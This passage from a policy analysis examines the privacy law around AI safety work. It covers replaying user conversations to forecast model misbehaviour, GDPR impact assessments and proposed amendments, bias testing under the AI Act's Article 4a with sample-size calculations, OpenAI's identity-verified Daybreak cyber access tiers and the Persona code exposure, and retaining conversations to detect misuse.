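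OpenAI's difficult prompts also came from real users, and the company had selected them because earlier models had responded badly to them. The experiment therefore compares a random sample of real conversations with a hand-picked one, so it doesn't quite settle whether real conversations predict behaviour better than written prompts. The researchers reasonably treat the hand-picked set as a strong representative of traditional tests, but they didn't measure how well prompts written from scratch predict misbehaviour. Written attacks are also still needed to test for harms that almost never appear in ordinary chat.

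Williams and colleagues separated two causes of forecast error, the use of conversations from an older model and differences between the test set-up and the live product. The differences in set-up caused most of the largest errors, so more conversations would not have fixed the worst forecasts. If the set-up had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A developer with poor forecasts should therefore check its test software before asking for more data.

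Older conversations may not help much. The researchers used conversations from a long period, but later analysis suggested that the most recent ones might have predicted better. Product updates during the same months make this uncertain, but the finding still weakens the argument for keeping years of chats as test material.

A developer can also calculate how many conversations it needs. The researchers aimed to find any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least about three of every 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, a random sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such case, though the judge still has to recognise it. If a failure matters only when it occurs in more than one in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 30,000 is enough.

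Public conversations such as WildChat's, which date from 2023 and 2024, are the obvious alternative to try first. Using 100,000 of these conversations per model, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is weak for ranking two similar models, but it may be enough for a release decision if the forecast is far from the limit. Suppose a developer tolerates one failure in every 1,000 replies and the forecast from WildChat is one in 100,000. Even if the forecast is ten times too low, the failure rate is within the limit, and the developer has little reason to use its users' private chats for this question.

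Public collections of conversations matter more to outside evaluators because, as OpenAI points out, laboratories usually cannot share private ones. Outside evaluators also rarely see a model's written reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the WildChat test, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, require much more data. To replay about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, the researchers used a model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, an automated judge picked the imitation as the real session in 11.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to 49.5% once that model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For an office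 assistant, the equivalent might be an employee's emails, calendar and files, which contain far more about other people than a chat does. A developer should try invented emails, calendars and files first, although they would be less realistic.

OpenAI calls the replayed conversations "de-identified", a word that the EDPB says companies should not use if people are still identifiable. Removing a name may not hide a user who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job. If some records in a set remain personal and the company doesn't handle them separately, the GDPR applies to the whole set. The user's permission doesn't cover the colleague or former husband they describe. A developer should normally assume that replayed conversations are personal data, have software read them first, show people only the replies it flags, and delete the copies once it has compared the forecast with behaviour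 after release, though it can keep the totals.

### The impact assessment

A developer that replays hundreds of thousands of conversations will often need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article's examples include large-scale use of special category data and systematic monitoring of public places.

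In the assessment, the company describes how it plans to use the data and why, examines whether that use is necessary and proportionate, estimates the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures to reduce them. If it has a data protection officer (an internal adviser on privacy law), it must ask for the officer's advice. If a high risk remains despite the measures, it must consult the national privacy authority before it starts using the data. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example if it decides to replay conversations with attached files.

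A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) considers the risk to people from the use of their data, which can differ greatly from the model's risk tier. For example, testing a model that writes dangerous attack code may not require a DPIA if the test uses invented networks, but testing a recipe assistant might require one if the developer replays chats in which users discuss eating disorders.

Following the procedure for each item of personal data gives a company most of what it needs for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA): the decision, the alternatives it tried, the limits and the deletion date. When a company claims that a model is anonymous, the European Data Protection Board wants authorities to check the company's records for any DPIA, or the reasons it decided none was necessary, and for the data protection officer's advice. A company that doesn't carry out a DPIA should therefore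 record why.

### How far the proposed GDPR changes have got

The European Commission has proposed changing these rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Its new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they need personal data to develop or operate AI. Member states' governments have since negotiated the proposal in the Council. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, a February 2026 draft kept the article, a May draft reduced it to an explanatory recital, and a September draft restored it as Article 88 bis.

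The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but this did not change the law. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (24 November 2026). That may take some work, since Parliament's members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Companies have to follow the existing GDPR until the two institutions agree.

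Critics and supporters read the new article differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that noyb, a privacy group, believes the law would presume that a company's interest outweighs people's rights, so companies would no longer have to show it. But TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* says the Council's text specifies that developing or running AI is not in itself a legitimate interest. A company would still have to explain why it needs the data and what alternatives it considered. If that account is right, noyb overstates the change.

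European Law Blog makes a more modest criticism. The legitimate interest test would keep its three parts, but a general approval of AI in the law could influence how companies and authorities judge necessity and balance. TecnoAndroid reports that the Council also dropped the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. People would instead have the ordinary right to object, which a company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

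The other main change, Article 9(2)(k), would allow some special category data to remain in the material used to develop or run AI. The Council added safeguards to it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. European Law Blog reports that a recital in the 2 October draft excluded data that users give to a system while it is in use. If that limit is kept, Article 9(2)(k) wouldn't cover the illnesses and religious beliefs mentioned in replayed conversations, even if Article 88 bis made it easier to use the rest of those conversations.

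The Council wants one EU-wide list of high-risk uses of personal data, which would make it clearer when a company needs a DPIA. The Council also wants to add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data counts as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this article follows the same approach as the EDPB's draft guidelines, so whether pseudonymised data counts as personal would still depend on who holds it.

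### Testing whether a model discloses personal data

A company that trains a model on personal data also has to consider whether the model could reveal it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the company or anybody else is reasonably likely to use.

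Some models, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice, can't meet these conditions because of their purpose. For others, national authorities decide case by case. They look at how the company selected and filtered its training data, whether its training methods limit memorisation, and the number, frequency and quality of its tests. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The company should keep records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

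According to the EDPB, authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, and for one that only employees can use. A filter that blocks private details in a model's answers lowers the risk that people will get those details by asking questions, but it may do nothing against somebody who has the model's weights. A developer that publishes the weights therefore can't rely on tests of the filtered product.

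Collecting less personal data reduces the testing needed because a model can't memorise a record it never received. Suppose a bank trains its chatbot on transcripts from 50,000 customers, with six private details about each, so the model could disclose up to 300,000 details. If the bank removes four of the six before training, 100,000 remain. If it trains on invented conversations that contain no real details, it has none from this source to test for. The bank would still have to consider personal data that the original developer used. The EDPB expects a company that deploys somebody else's model to check appropriately whether the developer broke the law in training it, and to check in more detail when the use is riskier.

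Using fewer customers' records doesn't always reduce the risk proportionally. A model trained many times on a small set of records may memorise each one more thoroughly, and unusual or precise records are easier to link to a person. The EDPB's list of useful documentation includes the ratio of training data to model size for this sort of reason. Removing fields and identifying details is therefore a safer way to reduce the risk than using fewer records but leaving them intact.

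Testing can require personal data, because a tester has to know a customer's address to recognize whether the model has revealed it. The bank can avoid some of this by adding fictional customers to the training data and checking whether the model later reveals their details. If it does, real customers are probably at risk too. Finding no leaks is weaker evidence that real customers are safe, especially if the fictional records are less distinctive than the real ones, so the bank may still need to test with a small, restricted sample of real records.

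## Sensitive data for bias testing

A company can't measure whether an AI system treats ethnic or religious groups differently without some information about who belongs to them, and both ethnicity and religion are special category data. The company may release a system that discriminates if it collects too little of this data, but collecting too much leaves it holding a file of people's ethnicity or religion that someone could steal or misuse.

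### Why removing ethnicity isn't enough

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) argues that keeping ethnicity out of an AI system doesn't prevent discrimination, because other data can stand in for it. If ethnic groups tend to live in different neighbourhoods, a bank's mortgage system that uses postcodes may reject more people from one group, even though it has no data on ethnicity. To find out whether postcodes act as a proxy in this way, the bank has to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants.

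The Dutch Education Executive Agency, which pays student grants, faced this problem. Students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, so some register a false address, and the agency used software to identify students likely to be doing this. In van Bekkum's simplified version of the case, the software uses three factors: the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. None of them refers to ethnicity. To test them, the agency would measure how closely each factor is related to ethnicity and then try to predict ethnicity from all three, since factors that look harmless separately can together act as a proxy.

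Algorithm Audit examined the real system but lacked data on the students' ethnicity. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode were a poor substitute because they describe everybody in an area, not just students with grants. The auditors instead tested for bias against groups outside the protected categories. Van Bekkum thinks such a test can give a first impression of whether a system is biased, but the agency would still need sensitive data to find effects on a particular ethnic group.

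### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

EU anti-discrimination directives cover six characteristics: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. All but age and gender are special category data, which the GDPR prohibits using unless an exception applies. A company can test for age or gender discrimination under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

One exception is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and someone applying for a job or a loan may not feel able to refuse. Another covers substantial public interests such as fighting discrimination, but it requires a specific EU or national law. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that provided such an exception for bias testing.

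Article 10(5) of the AI Act filled part of this gap in 2024 by letting providers of high-risk systems use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in their training, validation and testing datasets. It did not cover deployers or systems outside the high-risk category. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that a Dutch dating app could, and had to, change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps aren't high-risk under the Act, so the developer couldn't use Article 10(5) to check whether its changes worked.

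The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a that would cover all AI systems and models, and both providers and deployers. Parliament and the Council both supported the change, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, but still had to agree on the safeguards. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and it entered into force three days later. It is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are not yet law.

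Providers of high-risk systems don't have to examine their data for bias until December 2027 at the earliest. Parliament and the Council wanted Article 4a to apply sooner so that these providers could lawfully prepare.

### The six conditions

Article 4a sets six conditions, and a company must meet all of them as well as the GDPR's own rules.

The first condition is that the company cannot effectively detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It therefore has to consider the alternatives seriously and try them where it can.

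An organisation that needs special category data for bias testing must set technical limits on its reuse and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. For example, a bank could store applicants' ethnicity under codes in a separate table that its marketing and lending software can't read. The organisation must also document access to the data and restrict it to authorised people with a duty of confidentiality.

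Nobody outside the company may receive or access the data. This stops the data from spreading but complicates outside audits. A bank's outside auditor may have to give its test program to the bank's staff to run, and receive only the totals. An employer also can't send applicants' ethnicity to the maker of its recruitment software, even if only the maker can fix the bias. The employer could still report the error rate for each group if the groups are large enough that the figures don't identify anybody.

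The company must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the test finds no bias, only the retention period sets a limit, so the company should choose a short one. But a company that substantially updates its system a year later may then have to ask people for the same information again.

Finally, the company must record why it strictly needed special category data to detect and correct the bias, and why other data would not have been enough.

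### Deployers and systems that aren't high-risk

Paragraph 2 of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The six conditions still apply, and the data must also be strictly necessary for dealing with biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The dating app could now rely on this paragraph. The European Parliament and Council give the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from using public services.

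The paragraph ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation" to detect and correct bias. The app's developer may test for ethnic bias, but Article 4a doesn't require it to. Anti-discrimination law still applies to the app's results. A developer that never tests may not know that it is breaking that law, but it also avoids creating evidence that somebody could use against it in court.

The GDPR requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, in addition to an exception for special category data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground for providers of high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires them to examine their datasets for bias. A company that relies on paragraph 2 has no such duty under the Act, so it will probably need a different ground. For a private company this would often be legitimate interest, which gives people a right to object.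 If many people in one group object, the remaining sample may no longer represent that group.

### What the EDPB and EDPS asked for

The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, commented on the Commission's proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026). They supported a wider permission in principle but wanted tighter wording. The table compares their main requests with the law that Parliament and the Council adopted.

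| Issue | Commission's proposal | EDPB and EDPS request | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of necessity | "Necessary" for high-risk providers, "necessary and proportionate" for others | "Strictly necessary" for everybody | "Strictly necessary" for everybody |
| Use outside high-risk systems | Allowed for the same purposes as in high-risk systems | Only where the possible harm from bias is serious enough | Only for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination |
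| Examples of such systems | None | Specific examples in a recital | One example, permits and licences |
| Duty to test | Unclear, because paragraph 1 "may apply" | A clear statement if the law intends a duty | No duty under paragraph 2 |

They got most of what they wanted. The change to "strictly necessary" matters most, because EU courts interpret that phrase narrowly and expect a precise purpose. They succeeded only partly on seriousness. The final law lists the kinds of harm that count but doesn't say how serious the harm must be, so even a small difference in treatment could qualify if it is unlawful. The single example also won't help a company much in deciding whether its music recommendations or customer-service chatbot qualify.

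### How many people a bias test needs

Strict necessity also limits how many people's data a company may use. Van Bekkum points out that a company can often test a sample instead of its full dataset, and can find the smallest adequate sample with a power analysis. For this analysis, the company must decide the smallest difference between groups it wants to detect.

Suppose the grant agency's software wrongly flags 10% of honest students in one group and 15% in another. The number of people it needs from each group is approximately:

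n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% two-sided significance, so if the software treated both groups equally, the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

The agency needs about 683 people per group if the error rates are 10% and 15%, and about 3,840 if they are 10% and 12%. Narrowing the gap from 5 percentage points to 2 means testing more than five times as many people, because the required number depends on the square of the gap.

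Collecting far fewer people's data can be worse than collecting none. With 100 students per group, the agency would have only about a 19% chance of detecting the gap between 10% and 15%. It would intrude on the privacy of 200 people for a test that would probably miss the gap, and might then cite the result as evidence that the software is fair.

A much larger sample needs its own justification. With 20,000 people per group, the agency could detect a gap of less than one percentage point. That might be worthwhile for software that decides who receives a grant, since one percentage point could affect thousands of students. If the agency would change the software only for a gap of five points or more, it has no reason to collect 40,000 people's ethnicity.

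The groups don't have to be the same size. If the minority group has the higher error rate, the agency could test 500 of its members and about 1,420 people from the majority, with the same power as testing 683 from each. This plan involves fewer people from the minority, who may have more to fear from a leak, but about 550 more people in total. With fewer than about 400 people from the minority, no number from the majority would give the test 80% power. A company that can't reach that number can't reliably detect a five-point gap, and it should say so instead of reporting that it found no bias.

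Comparing more groups also takes more data from each group, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If the agency compares five minority groups with the majority and applies a standard correction (a 1% significance level for each comparison), it needs about 1,016 people per group instead of 683. A company should therefore decide in advance which groups it has reason to worry about.

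These figures count only people for whom the company knows whether the system made a mistake. The agency can't calculate how often it flags honest students without knowing which students were honest. It should establish this for a random sample of students before asking about ethnicity, so that it doesn't collect sensitive data it can't use.

### Alternatives to asking people

Before a company collects special category data, it has to consider synthetic data. For example, it can invent pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the recruitment software gives the CVs with Turkish names lower scores, the company has found a problem without using anybody's personal data. But such pairs can't show how the software treats real Turkish applicants whose postcodes, schools or career paths also differ from those of other applicants.

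Synthetic records that imitate a real population could show this, but as van Bekkum notes, creating them requires a representative sample of real sensitive data. They can't add evidence that the sample didn't contain. If a company generates 100,000 records from 200 real people, it still has evidence from only 200 people, and the usual formula would greatly overstate the test's power.

A company can also infer people's groups from their surnames or addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups and make the gap between their error rates look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size and a program identifies 80% of each correctly. True error rates of 10% and 15% would then appear as 11% and 14%, and the company would need about 1,900 people per group instead of 683.

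The problem is much worse for a small minority. If one person in ten belongs to the minority and the program is right 80% of the time, only about 31% of the people it assigns to the minority belong there. The five-point gap would appear as about 1.4 points, and the company would need roughly 7,700 people in each assigned group to detect it. The method that seemed less intrusive would involve guessing the ethnicity of many more people, usually without asking them.

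A company could correct for these mistakes if it knew how often they happened, but to find out, it would need to know some people's real ethnicity. Van Bekkum makes a similar point about a published method that claims to avoid sensitive data. The idea that a surname reveals ethnicity is also legally doubtful, because the Court of Justice held in a 2017 case that a single criterion cannot determine ethnic origin.

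Asking volunteers for their ethnicity avoids having to guess it, although people in different countries may understand "ethnicity" differently. The larger problem is that the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the software wrongly flags 15% of honest students in a minority group, and those students trust the agency less as a result. If only 10% of the flagged students answer the survey, but 20% of the group's other honest students do, the error rate among volunteers will be only about 8%. If the majority's error rate is 10%, and its flagged and unflagged students respond at the same rate, the software will appear to treat the minority better than the majority. A larger survey with the same response pattern would have the same bias but a smaller margin of error, so the wrong result would look more reliable.

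A trusted third party may already have the information. Van Bekkum suggests national statistics offices as a source of anonymised data. In one arrangement, the grant agency would send its decisions to the statistics office, which would match them with its own records and return only the error rate for each group. The agency would never learn any student's ethnicity, and the results would include students who ignore surveys. The results would depend on how well the records match and on whether the office's categories fit the groups at risk of discrimination. An office that records country of birth, for example, may miss discrimination against people whose grandparents immigrated.

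Using a suitable third party, where one exists, looks like the best option for ethnicity, but it may not have data on religion or sexual orientation. The company may then have to choose between running a voluntary survey, with a check on who answered, and making a weaker claim about how fair its system is.

### Too narrow or open to abuse

Van Bekkum welcomed Article 10(5) but argued that it was too narrow to help find much discrimination. It applied only to the provider, who may not know how customers use the system, and only to bias in datasets. The dating app recommended people according to the likes of similar users, so its bias may have come from the algorithm or from the mix of people who had joined. Correcting the dataset might do little to reduce that bias. The developer might instead have to change how the app shows users to one another or advertise to groups with few members.

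Article 4a deals with part of this criticism. Deployers may now test systems they use, and paragraph 2 doesn't mention datasets. But paragraph 1 still refers to the rules on datasets, so the maker of a recruitment tool seems to have narrower permission than an employer who uses it. Continuous monitoring also remains difficult because companies must delete the data. Van Bekkum thinks legislators left monitoring out of Article 10(5) on purpose, to stop providers from using sensitive data throughout a system's life. This limit protects privacy, but bias that develops after release may go unnoticed.

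The EDPB and EDPS worried more about abuse. Paragraph 2 potentially covers every company that makes or uses AI, and the AI Act doesn't define bias. A lender could announce a vague plan to "check for bias", ask all its customers about their religion and keep the answers for years. That would break several of the six conditions, but customers would struggle to find out because the records that justify the collection are internal.

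A power analysis would make this kind of abuse easier to catch. If a lender says it is looking for a five-point gap but has recorded the religion of 200,000 customers, a data protection authority can ask why it needs so many records. Article 4a doesn't explicitly require a power analysis, but a company would struggle to show strict necessity without one.

The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. The EDPB and EDPS acknowledged that undetected bias may put more people at risk after release than the test does, and van Bekkum accepts that the safeguards make sense. The bigger weakness of Article 4a may be that testing is optional outside the high-risk category. A careful company now has a lawful way to test for ethnic bias, but it has to pay for the test and protect the data. A competitor that would rather not know about the bias can release its system without testing for it.

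## Identity checks for access to higher-risk models

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required identity checks for access to several of its stronger models. Such a check collects data from everyone who wants access, while a bias test needs sensitive data from only a sample of people. The company also has to keep some record of the people it checks if it wants its bans to last, rather than deleting the data afterwards as it would with a bias test.

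### From verified organisations to Daybreak

The checks began with customers who use OpenAI's API to build its models into their own software. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that these customers would have to become a "Verified Organization" to use some future models. To qualify, an organisation needed somebody to present a government-issued ID. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, one developer complained that they had bought credit to try two new models, o3 and o4-mini, but could not use either.

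OpenAI said it required identity checks so that its advanced models would be used safely. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests further motives, including protecting the models from theft, enforcing usage limits and linking harmful prompts to real people. These are an analyst's guesses, but the purpose matters because a check needed for one purpose may be excessive for another. To enforce usage limits, for example, OpenAI can count an account's requests without knowing who owns it.

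OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) points out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it. Blocking every such request hinders defenders, so OpenAI offered vetted people and organisations access with fewer restrictions.

In August, OpenAI divided this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for customers with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available with Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access mainly helps with more routine defensive work that OpenAI's filters might otherwise interrupt.

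The table shows the rules that OpenAI had in place by late November 2026.

| Access | Who can get it | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | No Daybreak check | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults with an eligible paid plan, and organisations | ID and a physical security key for individuals; a separate review for organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but usually not from Astra |
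| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Separate approval and stronger verification | Fewer refusals from Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | A security review and a list of permitted internet addresses | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic collect

Persona, an identity-verification company, checks individuals who apply for Daybreak. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the process uses a government ID, "know-your-customer" checks like those banks use, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

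OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* asks for an original, physical ID with a full name, date of birth and photo, and sometimes a selfie. The selfie becomes special category data if software uses it to identify the person by their face. For a business, OpenAI asks for the legal name and address, and may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant has authority to act for the business. Some services require both checks, but advertisers currently need only the business check.

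Anthropic also uses Persona to check identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to show a photo ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Persona stores the images. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy them or use them to train its models. Anthropic also says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but its contract lets Persona use the data to improve its own fraud prevention, which is a second purpose that needs separate justification.

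Neither company's help page on verification gives a retention period. Anthropic says it has set limits for Persona but doesn't state them. Applicants need to know the retention period to judge the burden, since an image that Persona deletes within an hour exposes them to far less risk than one it keeps for years.

### The exposed Persona code

In February 2026, security researchers published a blog post about Persona code they had found on a public server. In *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, Gioino (2026) reported that the nearly 2,500 files described 269 checks. These included facial recognition against watchlists and searches for bad press in 14 categories, such as terrorism and espionage.

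Persona confirmed that the files were public. Harris (2026), the company's director of security, writes in *Post-incident review* that they were source maps, which turn a web page's compressed code back into readable code. An engineer had left them on a test server, which Persona disabled 24 minutes after its security team heard about the post. Harris says the server held no customer data and that anyone who uses Persona's website already downloads the same code in compressed form.

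The files showed what Persona's software could do, but not which checks OpenAI had switched on. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, told Gioino that the 269 checks were options for clients to choose from. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer used them all (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

Some people online inferred that Persona was reporting ChatGPT users to FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions. Song denied this in emails published in *the watchers, pt. 2* by one of the researchers, under the name Celeste (2026). He wrote that only financial institutions used the reporting function, with their own credentials. Celeste could not verify his denial, but the code did not prove that Persona was reporting ChatGPT users.

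The researchers had better evidence about a service called "openai-watchlistdb". Public certificate records indicated that it had been running since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI introduced organisation verification. Song confirmed that the service existed and said it compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists. He also said it stored nothing and used no biometrics, but outsiders cannot check either claim. His account supports the researchers' main point about the service, that OpenAI's screening involved more than the ID check its customers could see.

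The researchers also found signs that Persona could keep data for up to three years, while Celeste wrote that OpenAI had publicly stated a one-year limit. Song said that customers choose how long data is kept, up to a maximum he didn't specify, and that Persona redacts most data immediately after a check.

In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform, through a contractor. According to Discord, the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety staff. Companies should therefore restrict access to the ID copies that staff handle during appeals as carefully as access to the main database.

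### What an identity check can do

An identity check is suitable for some purposes. OpenAI allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, so a banned user who wants to return needs another person's documents, not just a new email address. If a verified user attacks a hospital, the company can also tell investigators whose account it was. Knowing this may deter some people.

However, a passport doesn't show what its owner intends to do. A professional who tests a bank's security and a criminal who wants to rob the bank may both have genuine passports and no criminal record. OpenAI also asks applicants about their planned work and makes them promise to attack only systems they own or have permission to test, but a criminal can lie about the work and break the promise.

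Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them plan an attack. An identity check requires all 10,000 to hand over a document. It stops six of the ten attackers and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest applicants, or about 200 people with legitimate work to do. Stopping those six could easily justify the check if each would have shut down a hospital, but probably not if they could have done the same with an unrestricted model from another company.

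Such mistakes happen. In a forum post titled *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes being locked out because the name on a Taiwanese ID was in Chinese and the name on the OpenAI account was in English. OpenAI has also acknowledged a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some people's Blue access and asked them to reapply. Its support staff can't override a rejection. People who fail verification can still use the standard models, which limits the harm, but a security researcher may lose a tool that a project depends on.

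### Evidence that the checks reduce misuse

OpenAI's August announcement shows that approved users can do more, but it gives no figures for how much misuse the identity checks prevent. Their effect would be hard to isolate because OpenAI combines them with monitoring, account security, limits on approved uses and legal promises. A low rate of abuse among Daybreak members could also mean few attackers had applied.

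Age checks on social media offer a rough comparison. Malwarebytes reports that Australia's internet regulator counted about 4.7 million closed accounts after the country banned under-16s from several platforms. But interviews with teenagers, parents and researchers suggested that many children were still getting in through simple workarounds. The number of closed accounts was therefore a poor measure of how many children had stopped using the platforms. A skilled hacker has more resources than a teenager, but OpenAI's checks are stricter than many age checks.

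OpenAI could publish more useful evidence without naming anybody. It could report how many verified accounts per thousand it bans for cyber abuse, and how many banned people try to return with the same ID. It could also compare abuse before and after it introduced a check, while keeping the monitoring the same. Even if abuse fell, some attackers might have switched to another model. OpenAI predicted in February that many capable cyber models would soon be available, including some that anybody can download.

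### Passkeys and stolen accounts

Applicants prove their identity only when they apply, so someone who later steals an account also gets its access. To prevent this, OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to register a passkey on a physical security key. At each login, the key signs a new challenge from OpenAI using a secret code that never leaves the key, and OpenAI checks the signature against a matching public code. Members don't use a password, so a fake login page can't capture one.

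Mitchell (2026) reported the requirement in July in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September to comply, but its current Daybreak instructions list 1 October as the deadline.

This protection requires very little extra personal data. OpenAI receives the public code and information about the key's model, which many other people may also own. Requiring a selfie at every login instead would also make theft harder, but it would mean scanning members' faces hundreds of times a year. Passkeys offer at least comparable protection and are far less intrusive, so selfies would fail the necessity question.

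Passkeys have drawbacks too. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that people have to buy and replace the keys, that some users with limited sight or dexterity may struggle with them, and that they may be unavailable in some countries. A criminal might also steal a session that is already logged in. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the setting that members must turn on, reduces this risk by shortening sessions. It also disables recovery by email and text message, so a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

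One of OpenAI's rules seems to require more personal data than necessary. If a member loses access because their account no longer meets the security requirements, they have to fix the settings and then verify their identity again. This makes sense if someone else may now control the account, but it is harder to justify when the member turned off a setting by mistake and can still log in with the original key.

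### Checking something other than identity

Vetting organisations is one alternative to collecting individuals' IDs. OpenAI can check a security firm's registration and business, and the firm can decide which employees need access. OpenAI says it may verify an enterprise this way instead of checking individuals' identities. It also reserves Red access almost entirely for organisations, so some people may use its most powerful cyber models without showing OpenAI a passport, even though a freelancer has to show one for the weaker Blue tier.

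Vetting organisations has its own weaknesses. Criminals can register a company, and an employer may forget to revoke a former employee's access. Independent researchers, who find many security flaws, may not belong to an organisation that can vouch for them. A university or professional body could vouch for some of them, though it would need a reliable way to withdraw its approval.

Another option is a credential that proves one fact and hides the rest. For example, an applicant could prove that they are over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. To make bans last, the credential could give OpenAI the same code every time that person applied, and give other companies different codes. In Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn't secure*, Song describes a related "double-blind" arrangement in which Persona would briefly know who somebody was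 but not what they were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic currently reject digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, which rules out one obvious way to deliver such credentials.

For some cybersecurity work, the most useful thing to check is whether the applicant controls the system they want to test. The company offering the model could ask them to place a particular file on the server, which normally requires access. This would be more direct evidence of permission than a passport, although a hacker who had already broken in could pass, and the check wouldn't work for research on other people's open-source software.

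The benefit of an ID check depends on what OpenAI would do without it. If OpenAI would otherwise withhold a model, the check gives legitimate researchers access they wouldn't have had. Such access can help them find security flaws. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and reported them to Google. An ID check on an independent researcher who wants a model like this is fairly easy to defend, provided that OpenAI deletes the images promptly and no organisation can vouch for the researcher. It is harder to defend for Blue access, where the extra capability is smaller, and hardest for a general-purpose model that a developer wants to use in a shopping app.

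## Storing user conversations to detect misuse

A company can verify who opened an account with an identity check, but to learn whether that person is planning an attack, it has to look at what they ask the model to do, and sometimes keep a record of it. In June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day storage of conversations a condition for businesses to use its most capable models. The condition also applied to businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them.

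Zero data retention always had exceptions. Anthropic keeps files that customers upload through its Files API until the customers delete them, even under a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. But for ordinary text, a bank or law firm could assume that the provider kept no copy that could leak.

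### Misuse that shows only across requests

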